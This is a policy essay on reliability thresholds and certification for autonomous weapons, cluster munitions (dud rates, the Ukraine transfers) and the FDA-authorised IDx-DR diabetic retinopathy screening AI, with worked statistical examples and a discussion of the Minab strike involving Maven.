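The directive also requires safety work under Military Standard 882E, which does contain some numbers. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and the standard's example scale classes a hazard as "improbable" if its chance of occurring is below one in a million over the life of an item. Engineers can rarely establish such a probability for software, so the standard has them rate how much control the software has, and requires the most thorough analysis and testing where software acts autonomously and a failure could kill. This is a sensible way to decide where to spend effort, but a certifier can learn from it only how carefully engineers looked for faults, not how often the weapon will fail.

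The directive requires more tests whenever a fielded system changes. Testers pay particular attention to its "operating states", such as searching or attacking, and to the table that shows which state can follow which. A change to that table may mean repeating the operational trials for the whole system. This approach suits conventional software better than trained neural networks, because retraining an image classifier may change which objects it identifies as tanks without changing any state or transition. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but it does not specify how many of the old trials testers must repeat.

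### Cuts at the test office

The independent test office has lost much of its capacity to check this work. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reduce its workforce and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the consequences.

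The reorganisation removed the senior executives who had served as deputy directors and significantly reduced the civilian staff, including the action officers who assess individual weapons. The remaining officers took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. Work on a support contract stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months, and officers lost some of their secure rooms for handling classified information. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes, but concludes that the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortages continue.

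Part of this evidence comes from action officers, who have an interest in a larger office. They told GAO that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". This claim is plausible, and it is their most worrying one because an unrecorded fault makes a weapon look more reliable than it is and is less likely to lead to a repair or a limit on use.

The officers also feared that the armed services would use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, to avoid some operational tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whichever route a programme takes. That rule is of little use if nobody has time to check compliance, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

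### Proposals in Congress

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive without asking Congress. In June 2026 several senators introduced bills to put similar rules into law, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version in its draft of the annual defence bill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Senator Adam Schiff the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Senator Mark Kelly the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*.

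| Proposal | Who certifies | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | The directive's reviewers, with the test office responsible for ensuring that systems work as anticipated | Criteria for verification, testing and evaluation, written into law |
| Gillibrand | One official, who must rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman | A written finding that eight requirements are met, including realistic tests, a list of known failure modes and continuous monitoring |
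| Schiff | The same three officials as in the directive at each stage, acting jointly | The directive's checks with additions, including tests with realistic civilian presence |
| Kelly | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | A review before fielding, for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision |

Kelly's bill would make the biggest change to who certifies a weapon, giving the decision to an office that neither buys the weapons nor fights with them. The committee adopted substantial parts of that bill, but the committee's text keeps the existing review and makes the test office responsible for ensuring that weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments". The directive's testing chapter already sets that standard, but the committee would make a single office answerable for it while the Pentagon is proposing to cut most of that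 office's budget. Gillibrand's bill would require one signature instead of the directive's three, but the Secretary would have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment of each category of system, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

The bills add detail to the evidence requirements but set no maximum failure rate. Gillibrand asks for testing "sufficient to assess" reliability, and Schiff asks for weapons whose outcomes are "sufficiently accurate". Schiff's bill does add useful restrictions. Supervised defences would lose their exemption if they covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, and would need a certificate that they can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operator could not choose new targets. The committee's text and Schiff's bill would both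 create a central record of failures and unintended behaviour, and the committee's would include near misses. Such a record could eventually be used to calculate failure rates in real use, if someone also counts the engagements in which nothing went wrong.

The committee's text largely follows a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill divides weapons into two levels by how much danger they would pose to people if they failed. The levels don't depend on how likely a failure is, so a weapon whose failure could kill would stay in the higher level however reliable it became.

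Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill with a different kind of limit, one that expires on a fixed date. For five years after the bill became law, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, except in missile defence. The sponsors presumably expect AI targeting to improve, but the check would last five years however reliable or unreliable the systems proved to be.

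William Bender, a retired Air Force general, raised the second of these problems in the Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He supports oversight by Congress but thinks the challenge will be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI gets better. A reliability threshold in the law would loosen the restrictions without a new vote each time.

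The Senate committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9, but a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July despite a 50–46 majority, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dates from 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. It has a section on deputy directors of operational test and evaluation, the rank that Hegseth's reorganisation removed, and another on an alternative route for testing some programmes, but it is unclear from these headings whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons survived.

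### The Minab school strike

At the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a missile hit a school in Minab. Small Wars Journal reports that 175 people died, mostly young girls. The building had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound until 2016 at the latest.

American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that analyses intelligence and evaluates possible targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

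Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, which led to speculation that Claude had picked the school. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven and the officials behind it bore much more responsibility than Claude. In his account, "people failed to update a database", and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. His explanation is plausible, but without the Pentagon's findings it is unclear whether AI proposed the school as a target, ranked it highly or merely displayed an old record that a person misread.

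If a person did select or approve the target, the directive's senior review would not have applied. A weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and exempt from that review, and software that only analyses intelligence may not count as a weapon system. Two of the 2026 proposals would close this gap. Gillibrand's bill covers AI that recommends targets for lethal attacks, and the House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend the directive to systems used in planning and target development.

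The strike also shows a problem with counting errors. The commanders did not intend to kill schoolchildren, but they apparently meant to hit that building. A test of whether the weapon hit the target its operator selected would count the strike as a success.

Human approval reduces errors only if the person can see something that the machine has missed. Suppose one in 100 proposed targets is wrong and a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes. Then 1,000 proposals lead to about one wrongful strike instead of ten. If the reviewer looks at the same outdated record as the machine, most of the ten mistakes will get through. The House bill's proposed check against a source that doesn't use AI would have helped at Minab only if that source was more up to date than the database. The reviewer also needs time. The New Yorker reported that a person could go from identifying a target in Maven to destroying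 it in four clicks.

The school is one known error among more than 1,000 strikes, but Maven's error rate can't be calculated from this because nobody has published how many other targets were wrong. Nor has anyone published an estimate of how many mistakes the same planners would have made without Maven.

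## The one percent limit on cluster munition duds

Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical reliability threshold, but the Pentagon once set one for cluster munitions. These are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosive bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing, and these duds can kill civilians decades later. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces could use only cluster munitions that left at most 1% of their bomblets unexploded. These weapons involve no AI, but the rule was a contingent restriction with a numerical threshold, and it is old enough to have a track record.

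### The rule and its reversal

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates signed the policy in June 2008. The limit was "unwaiverable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). Until the deadline, the senior commanders who run American operations could approve weapons with higher dud rates.

The limit affected purchases early on. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying one rocket warhead because up to 5% of its bomblets failed, and it later turned to alternative warheads. The old stockpile was a bigger problem. On 30 November 2017, 13 months before the deadline, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy with one that lets commanders approve use of the old weapons with no end date. The Pentagon will retire them only when it has enough replacements.

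New purchases must still meet the 1% limit or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds. A mechanism that disarms or destroys the bomblet within 15 minutes would qualify, according to The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know*.

The old weapons had not become more reliable. Shanahan cited stronger adversaries and several years of budgets that had "under-invested in replacement systems". Congress votes on those budgets, but the Pentagon drafts the requests, so the Pentagon was partly excusing itself from a deadline it had failed to prepare for.

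### The transfers to Ukraine

Since 2009, Congress has included its own limit in spending laws. The United States may not transfer cluster munitions unless their bomblets, "after arming", leave no more than 1% unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". The reference to intended environments ties the limit to an operational profile. The words "after arming" may create a loophole, because they seem to exclude bomblets that never armed, which still contain explosive.

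In July 2023 President Biden approved sending Ukraine 155 mm artillery shells filled with bomblets. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells, and its allies could not make enough. Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense for policy, said the cluster shells had a dud rate below 2.35%, based on five Pentagon tests between 1998 and 2020. The administration accepted that the export limit would normally block the transfer.

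The Biden administration got around the limit by using section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president provide aid without regard to the usual laws on foreign assistance and arms exports. The president has to determine that this is important to American security, but doesn't have to find that the weapons are reliable. Biden delegated the power to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who used it for up to $122 million of assistance. Six days later, the House of Representatives rejected a ban on such transfers by 276 votes to 147.

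Ukraine promised not to fire the shells in populated urban areas, to record where it used them and to clear the duds after the war. The export law goes further and requires recipients to agree not to use cluster munitions anywhere civilians normally live, which would include villages.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the cluster shells would fill a gap, possibly for months, until production of ordinary shells caught up. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025) counts at least seven announced transfers by October 2024, and the Congressional Research Service lists two more notices to Congress that November.

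### The policy in 2026

Shanahan's policy was still the latest in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million to buy a new cluster munition, the 155 mm XM1208 shell, from Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, as the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* reports. Each shell holds nine bomblets, and contractors put the dud rate below 1% "in testing conditions", according to Truthout's *Human Rights Groups Call on Congress to Stop Purchase of Israeli Cluster*.

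Older weapons may still be transferred too. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine 47,000 American-made 203 mm cluster shells and 2,524 cluster rockets, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye* (2026) noted that consent takes effect automatically after 15 days unless both chambers vote to block it, and that both were in recess. Türkiye and Ukraine were still negotiating some weeks later, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*.

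The published notice gives no dud rate. Nor does it explain how the transfer fits with the export limit, which Welch (2026), in *Statement on Cluster Munitions*, described in September as current law. (Peter Welch is a senator from Vermont, and his predecessor wrote the provision.)

### Test ranges and battlefields

To measure a dud rate, testers fire shells onto a range, count the bomblets that did not explode and divide by the number released. Large samples are easy to collect because each shell supplies many trials. By the rule of three, 300 bomblets without a dud would show a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) reports that each of the Turkish 203 mm shells holds 180 bomblets, so two shells would supply that many. But bomblets from one shell fall from the same height onto the same kind of ground,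 so their results are far from independent, and testers need many shells fired in varied conditions.

The main difficulty is that the dud rate depends on the conditions. A typical bomblet explodes when its fuze hits something hard at a suitable angle. Mud cushions the impact, and branches can catch the bomblet or tip it over. The rate also depends on air temperature, how the weapon was delivered, damage after the bomblets scatter, and age, which matters for shells stored for decades. Suppose bomblets fail 1% of the time on hard ground and 10% of the time in mud. On a battlefield that is 30% mud and 70% hard ground, the overall rate is 3.7%, but a test on a hard, dry range will give about 1% however many shells the testers fire.

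Some manufacturers claim dud rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists have frequently reported 10% to 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service. One report put the rate for Israeli cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 at 70% or more. Field figures can be too high, since clearance teams go where people have found duds and may have to guess how many bomblets fell. But the listed causes of failure are common in war, so actual dud rates are probably higher than manufacturers claim.

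The 47,000 Turkish shells hold 8.46 million bomblets. The table shows how many duds they would leave at different failure rates. The 2.35% figure comes from the 155 mm shells sent in 2023, and the rate for the older Turkish shells could be quite different.

| Dud rate | Where the rate comes from | Duds from 47,000 shells | Average per shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | The American limit | 84,600 | 1.8 |
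| 2.35% | Pentagon's ceiling for the shells sent in 2023 | 198,810 | 4.2 |
| 10% | Low end of clearance specialists' reports | 846,000 | 18 |
| 30% | High end of those reports | 2,538,000 | 54 |

Even at a 1% dud rate, about five shells in six would leave at least one dud. The total number of duds would exceed the 64,898 remnants that clearance teams destroyed in 2025 in all the countries that have joined the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. That count comes from Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of campaigners' yearly survey.

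A limit on the dud rate also doesn't account for the number of bomblets in a shell. An XM1208 with a 1% dud rate leaves an average of 0.09 duds, a twentieth of what a 203 mm shell leaves at the same rate. The two shells differ in power, so a fair comparison would be based on duds per target destroyed, but the American limit is 1% for both.

Casualties in Laos are a rough guide to the harm. The ICRC estimates that 9 million to 27 million unexploded bomblets remained there after the American bombing of the 1960s and 1970s, and they have caused over 10,000 civilian casualties, or about one for every 900 to 2,700 duds. At that ratio, the Turkish shells would eventually kill or injure about 30 to 95 civilians at a 1% dud rate, 75 to 220 at 2.35%, and 940 to 2,800 at 30%. Ukraine may clear its land faster than Laos has, so these figures are not a forecast. But weighing the shells' benefits against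 their harm requires an estimate of this kind, which depends heavily on which dud rate is right.

### Limits for landmines and a ban on cluster munitions

Governments had already set maximum failure rates for landmines in the 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the protocol, anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must be designed so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup called *self-deactivation*, which disables the mine when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

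Having two mechanisms makes this strict limit easier to test. Testers would need about 3,000 mines with no failures to show directly, with 95% confidence, that at most one in 1,000 fails. If the mechanisms fail independently, a mine design meets the limit when self-destruction fails in at most 10% of mines and deactivation in at most 1%. Testers could show those two rates with about 30 and 300 mines, though with somewhat less confidence in the combined result. This calculation could be wrong if the same fault can disable both mechanisms, but some designs avoid the worst case. If a mine needs battery power to explode, a dead battery may prevent self-destruction but also makes the mine harmless.

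The protocol leaves each government to judge its own mines, and it let governments delay compliance for old stock by up to nine years. It does not cover cluster bomblets, and negotiations on a separate protocol for those failed in 2011.

By then a group of countries led by Norway had left those talks and written the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of most cluster munitions, and sets no acceptable dud rate. A weapon is exempt if it has fewer than ten bomblets, and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. Inspectors can check these features without estimating a failure rate. The XM1208 has few enough bomblets, but the Army wants it for hitting "imprecisely located enemies within an area", which is hard to reconcile with the single-target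 requirement.

The treaty has 112 full members, and nobody has confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a member since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw. The ban has held up better than the Pentagon's limit, partly because the United States, Russia, China and other countries that wanted to keep the weapons never joined.

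### The case for relaxing the limit

Commanders value cluster munitions against targets that are spread out, moving, or not precisely located. Shanahan argued that giving up the weapons would reduce military strength, and that using them may cause less collateral damage than relying on ordinary explosives alone. American officials have warned that armies without cluster munitions would fire massed artillery barrages instead, destroying more infrastructure. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, said keeping the 2008 deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap".

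In the formula for setting a threshold, these are claims that the restriction itself does great harm. If they are right, they could justify a limit above 1%, supported by an estimate of the harm with and without the restriction. But Shanahan's policy sets no upper limit on the dud rate of the old weapons that a commander may approve.

Herby and Gabelnick (2024), in *No, NATO doesn't need to return to failed cluster munitions*, reply that more accurate and reliable weapons have become available since the Cold War. This is a good answer to the Pentagon, which had ten years to buy replacements, but a weaker one to Ukraine, which needed shells in 2023 and could not get enough ordinary ones. Ukraine would also be firing on its own territory, so its citizens would bear most of the risk from duds. Sullivan argued that this gave its government every incentive to be careful.

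Campaigners at the Cluster Munition Coalition also rejected the idea of a dud limit, arguing in *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008) that no approach based on failure rates would prevent unacceptable harm to civilians. Bomblets that work perfectly still scatter over a wide area and can hit anyone there. Handicap International recorded 1,063 casualties worldwide in 2025, 946 from attacks and 117 from remnants. One year's figures understate the danger of duds, which can last for decades, but even a dud rate of zero would not have prevented most of those 946 casualties. Unlike the objection to duds, the objection to firing cluster munitions into populated areas does not depend on how reliable the weapons are.

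Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, came close to the campaigners' view in March 2026 when he condemned Iran for using an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". The US government is buying cluster munitions too, and if Cooper is right, lowering the dud rate cannot make these or any others acceptable.

### When the certifier is also the user

The Pentagon set the 1% limit, ran the tests, wanted the weapons and planned the budget for replacing them. Its policy did not allow waivers of the limit, but the Pentagon could still replace the policy. It did so when compliance was about to become expensive, which is when a user has the strongest reason to relax its own standard.

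The export limit gave somewhat better protection because it was in law, so the Biden administration could not simply rewrite it. To waive the limit, the administration had to make a formal determination, cap the value of the assistance and notify Congress, which left a public record of the exception. But the waiver only required a judgement about American security. Congress could also require whoever grants an exception to publish the expected number of duds, the evidence for that number and a plan to pay for clearing them.

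A certifier outside the Pentagon could also check the test results against battlefield use. If Ukraine's records include how many shells it fired at each location, deminers could compare those numbers with the duds they find and calculate a dud rate. A rate near 10% would be strong grounds for stopping further transfers of the same shells, whatever the five Pentagon tests found.

The under secretary for policy, the job Kahl once held, also votes in both of the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon adopts numerical error limits for those weapons, its leaders will be able to drop the limits by memo, as Shanahan dropped the one percent limit, unless Congress puts them into law.

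## An AI that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor

The Pentagon certifies weapons that it also buys and uses, whereas American medical devices have an outside certifier, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On 11 April 2018 the FDA allowed a program called IDx-DR to examine photographs of the retina and decide whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist, without a clinician reading the images. IDx-DR was the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis on its own.

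IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. More than 24,000 Americans a year lose some or all of their sight to the disease. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. Software that works in a family doctor's office could reach many of the others. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the doctor gets one of two results: refer the patient to a specialist, or test again in 12 months.

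### The trial

The FDA relied mainly on one study, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators were ordinary clinic staff who had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The FDA then authorised the software only for similar patients and for the camera model used in the trial, so its permission had a fairly precise operational profile.

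IDx, which developed the software, paid for the study. To prevent interference, a contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company from accessing the images and results until the trial ended.

After the software produced its result, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs of each patient's eyes and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Three expert readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. Patients counted as sick if either eye had more than mild retinopathy, or swelling in the macula, the central part of the retina. This was harder than the usual laboratory test. An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a set of images where the experts graded the same pictures that the software analyzed.

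The researchers decided in advance that the trial would succeed if it ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck on each measure. Their targets, also set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes these targets as the performance thresholds.

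| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Floor to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Raw result | 173 of 198 sick patients (87.4%) | 556 of 621 healthy patients (89.5%) |
| Main estimate, from a statistical model | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Is the lower end above the floor? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the lower end above the target? | No | Yes |

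Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded its 85% target for sensitivity. It caught 173 of 198 sick patients, which is above 85%, but the lower end of the confidence interval was below the target. Software with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would do at least this well in about one trial in five. So the trial is strong evidence that IDx-DR catches more than three-quarters of sick patients, but only moderate evidence that it catches more than 85%. To show that it catches more than 85% with the same confidence and the same success rate, the researchers would have needed about four times as many sick patients, or roughly 800.

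### Patients without a result

Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the trial, and 819 of those had both a complete grading from the reading centre and a result from the software. Of the rest, 40 had no complete grading, and the software rejected the images of 33 as too poor. (Part of the FDA's summary gives these numbers as 35 and 38.) Among patients with a complete grading, the software therefore produced a result for 819 of 852, or 96.1% (confidence interval 94.6% to 97.3%). Nearly a quarter of patients needed eye drops to widen their pupils first.

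Ten of the 33 patients with rejected images had the disease, and the main estimate of sensitivity leaves them out. If they count as misses, sensitivity falls from 87% to 83%. However, the product's label tells clinics to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. If clinics referred all 33, sensitivity would be 88%, but 23 more people without the disease would also be sent to a specialist. If a certifier doesn't specify how to count cases without a result, the developer can raise the reported sensitivity by several percentage points by choosing a favorable method.

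The researchers recalculated sensitivity as if the software had been wrong about all 40 patients without a grading. It dropped to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, still above the floor.

The 73 patients without a usable comparison differed from the rest. Almost half had lenses that were clouded or could not be graded, compared with a tenth of the others. Black participants made up 47% of this group and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of those two percentages suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand trials. More than half of the 73 were missing the expert grading, not the software's result, so the gap is not evidence that IDx-DR works badly for Black patients. Among patients with usable results, the researchers found no significant effect of race on accuracy.

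### Misses and false alarms per 1,000 patients

Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough patients with the disease. Of the 500 patients with usable results who joined without this targeting, 97 (about 19%) had the disease. The table uses a prevalence of 20% and two lower ones, with ranges calculated from the ends of the confidence intervals.

| Share of patients with the disease | Sick patients missed per 1,000 tested | Healthy patients flagged per 1,000 tested | Share of flagged patients who are sick |
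|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 (18 to 36) | 74 (58 to 94) | 70% |
| 10% | 13 (9 to 18) | 84 (66 to 105) | 51% |
| 5% | 6 (4 to 9) | 88 (69 to 111) | 33% |

Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less urgent. From the photographs alone, experts found sight-threatening disease in 38 patients, and IDx-DR caught 37 of them. When the experts also used the scans, they found it in 51 patients, and IDx-DR caught 47. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 patients, and IDx-DR missed three of them.

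The trial did not compare the software with doctors. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73%, depending on the study. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are sick, and half of all patients see an ophthalmologist who catches 73% of cases. Then 73 sick patients would learn that they are sick, compared with 174 if all 1,000 took the IDx-DR test. The software would find more cases than the ophthalmologist as long as at least 42% of patients took the test. When a restriction causes this kind of harm, a lower reliability threshold is justified for lifting it, although the FDA weighed benefits and risks in words rather than numbers.

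The agency tolerated some misses because it reasoned that retinopathy advances slowly, so later tests would give more chances to find it, and that some missed patients would have a yearly eye examination anyway. But the software is most useful to people who skip those examinations. Repeating the test soon after a miss would not help much either. In a separate study, staff put each of 24 patients through the full procedure ten times, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them, so a miss is likely to recur until the disease gets worse.

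An eye doctor would also notice other diseases. IDx-DR flagged only five of the 11 trial participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, and its label warns doctors about this.

### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and makers have three main routes through its review:

- **Premarket approval** is the full review for high-risk devices. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective on its own evidence.
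- **De Novo classification** is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA writes rules for the whole type as it lets the first one in.
- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law, is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the *predicate*.

The FDA reviewed IDx-DR through its De Novo pathway and created a category of moderate-risk devices called retinal diagnostic software. Makers of these devices must measure sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions, report confidence intervals, print the results on the label and train operators. The requirements include no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the 85% and 82.5% targets in IDx-DR's trial did not become a rule for the category.

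The FDA's decision on IDx-DR opened the 510(k) route to later devices of the same type, with IDx-DR as the predicate (the device they are compared against), according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. The FDA has since cleared several rivals as equivalent to devices on the market, including EyeArt in August 2020 and iPredict-DR in July 2026 (FDA letter, 2026).

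Makers sometimes have to run a trial even when they claim equivalence to an existing device. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS, a rival to IDx-DR, with over 1,200 patients in total. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the company behind IDx-DR, now named Digital Diagnostics, ran at eight clinics for a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera.

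Evidence for smaller software changes can come from old data. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that Digital Diagnostics compared version 2.3 of IDx-DR with version 2.0 using data from the original trial. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* describes a similar comparison by EyeArt's maker, using images of 655 people from its earlier trial. Running both versions on the same images takes little work and can reveal small differences between them. But if engineers have already studied the software's mistakes on those patients, the new version may score better because they fitted it to those images.

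Sensitivity could also fall gradually when each new device is approved as equivalent to an earlier one. If a regulator accepted each device at two percentage points below its predicate, five generations would take sensitivity from 87% to 77%, though no single drop would look alarming. A fixed minimum for the whole category would prevent this.

### Updates agreed in advance

Engineers can often improve a model by training it on more images, but the retrained model is no longer the one tested in the trial. In 2018 IDx gave the FDA a protocol that specified how large a change would require a new submission. The agency now also accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets the maker make some significant changes without the new submission they would otherwise require. The plans are optional, and the FDA's record for EyeArt's 2020 clearance lists none.

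The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar, describes the three parts of a plan for changing a device. The maker lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one and what performance the new version must reach, and assesses the benefits and risks of all the changes together. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If a later change is on the list, passes the tests and follows the agreed methods, the maker can release it without another review. Otherwise the maker must determine whether the change needs a new submission, which it usually does.

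The first predetermined change control plans date from as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress later wrote such plans into law. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three routes to market.

These plans address when a retrained model has changed enough to need a new review, a question the Pentagon's directive leaves open. They also let the maker certify its own updates within limits the FDA has set. This is reasonable if the limits are tight, but a maker can retrain and test a model more than once. Suppose a retrained model falls just short of the required sensitivity and has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If the maker trains ten such models and tests each on a fresh set of patients,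 there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure.

The FDA also says a new product has to match its predicate as it was before any updates under a plan. This ties the comparison to a version the agency has reviewed. But if the updates have improved the predicate, new products only have to match the older, worse version.

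### Performance in ordinary clinics

Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its system, and the company accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Most of the recent field studies are of other products, and their results vary widely.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested one program on 343 people at a community health centre in Moga, India. The program detected 78.9% of cases that needed referral, with a specificity of 98.1%. It found only 9 of 34 cases of swelling of the macula, a sensitivity of 26.5%. Human graders could not read the images of 50 eyes, many of them with cataracts, but the program rejected only about four of those. A doctor who received a clear result for one of the others would not have known that the image was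 unreadable.

A camera with built-in AI did better at an outpatient clinic in Liberia. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 99.7%, but these figures imply that fewer than 1% of patients had disease that needed referral. They would be consistent with the camera detecting 10 of 11 such patients, which would give the sensitivity a confidence interval of 59% to nearly 100%.

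*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review, cites a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard. The same software would pass or fail an 85% threshold depending on how experts define the disease.

Few studies follow patients long enough to find out whether they keep their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most of the evidence concerns accuracy rather than outcomes. In a randomised trial, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026). That supports the argument about access, but screening benefits patients with disease only if they go on to get treatment.

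### Errors that nobody reports

*Post-market monitoring* means tracking a product's failures after the regulator permits it, so that the regulator can narrow or withdraw permission. This monitoring is unusually hard for an AI that works alone. When IDx-DR raises a false alarm, a specialist examines the patient and discovers the error, but a patient whose disease it misses goes home, and if their sight fails years later, probably nobody will connect this to the test. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes the related point that removing the clinician increases access but also removes any continual feedback.

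A maker could get that feedback by sending a random sample of patients with negative results to a specialist. At a prevalence of 20%, about 3.4% of patients with a negative result have the disease. If the software's sensitivity fell from 87% to 80%, perhaps because of a change in cameras or patients, that share would rise to 5.2%. Specialists would have to examine about 700 patients with negative results to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a product used in 1,000 clinics, that averages less than one patient per clinic.

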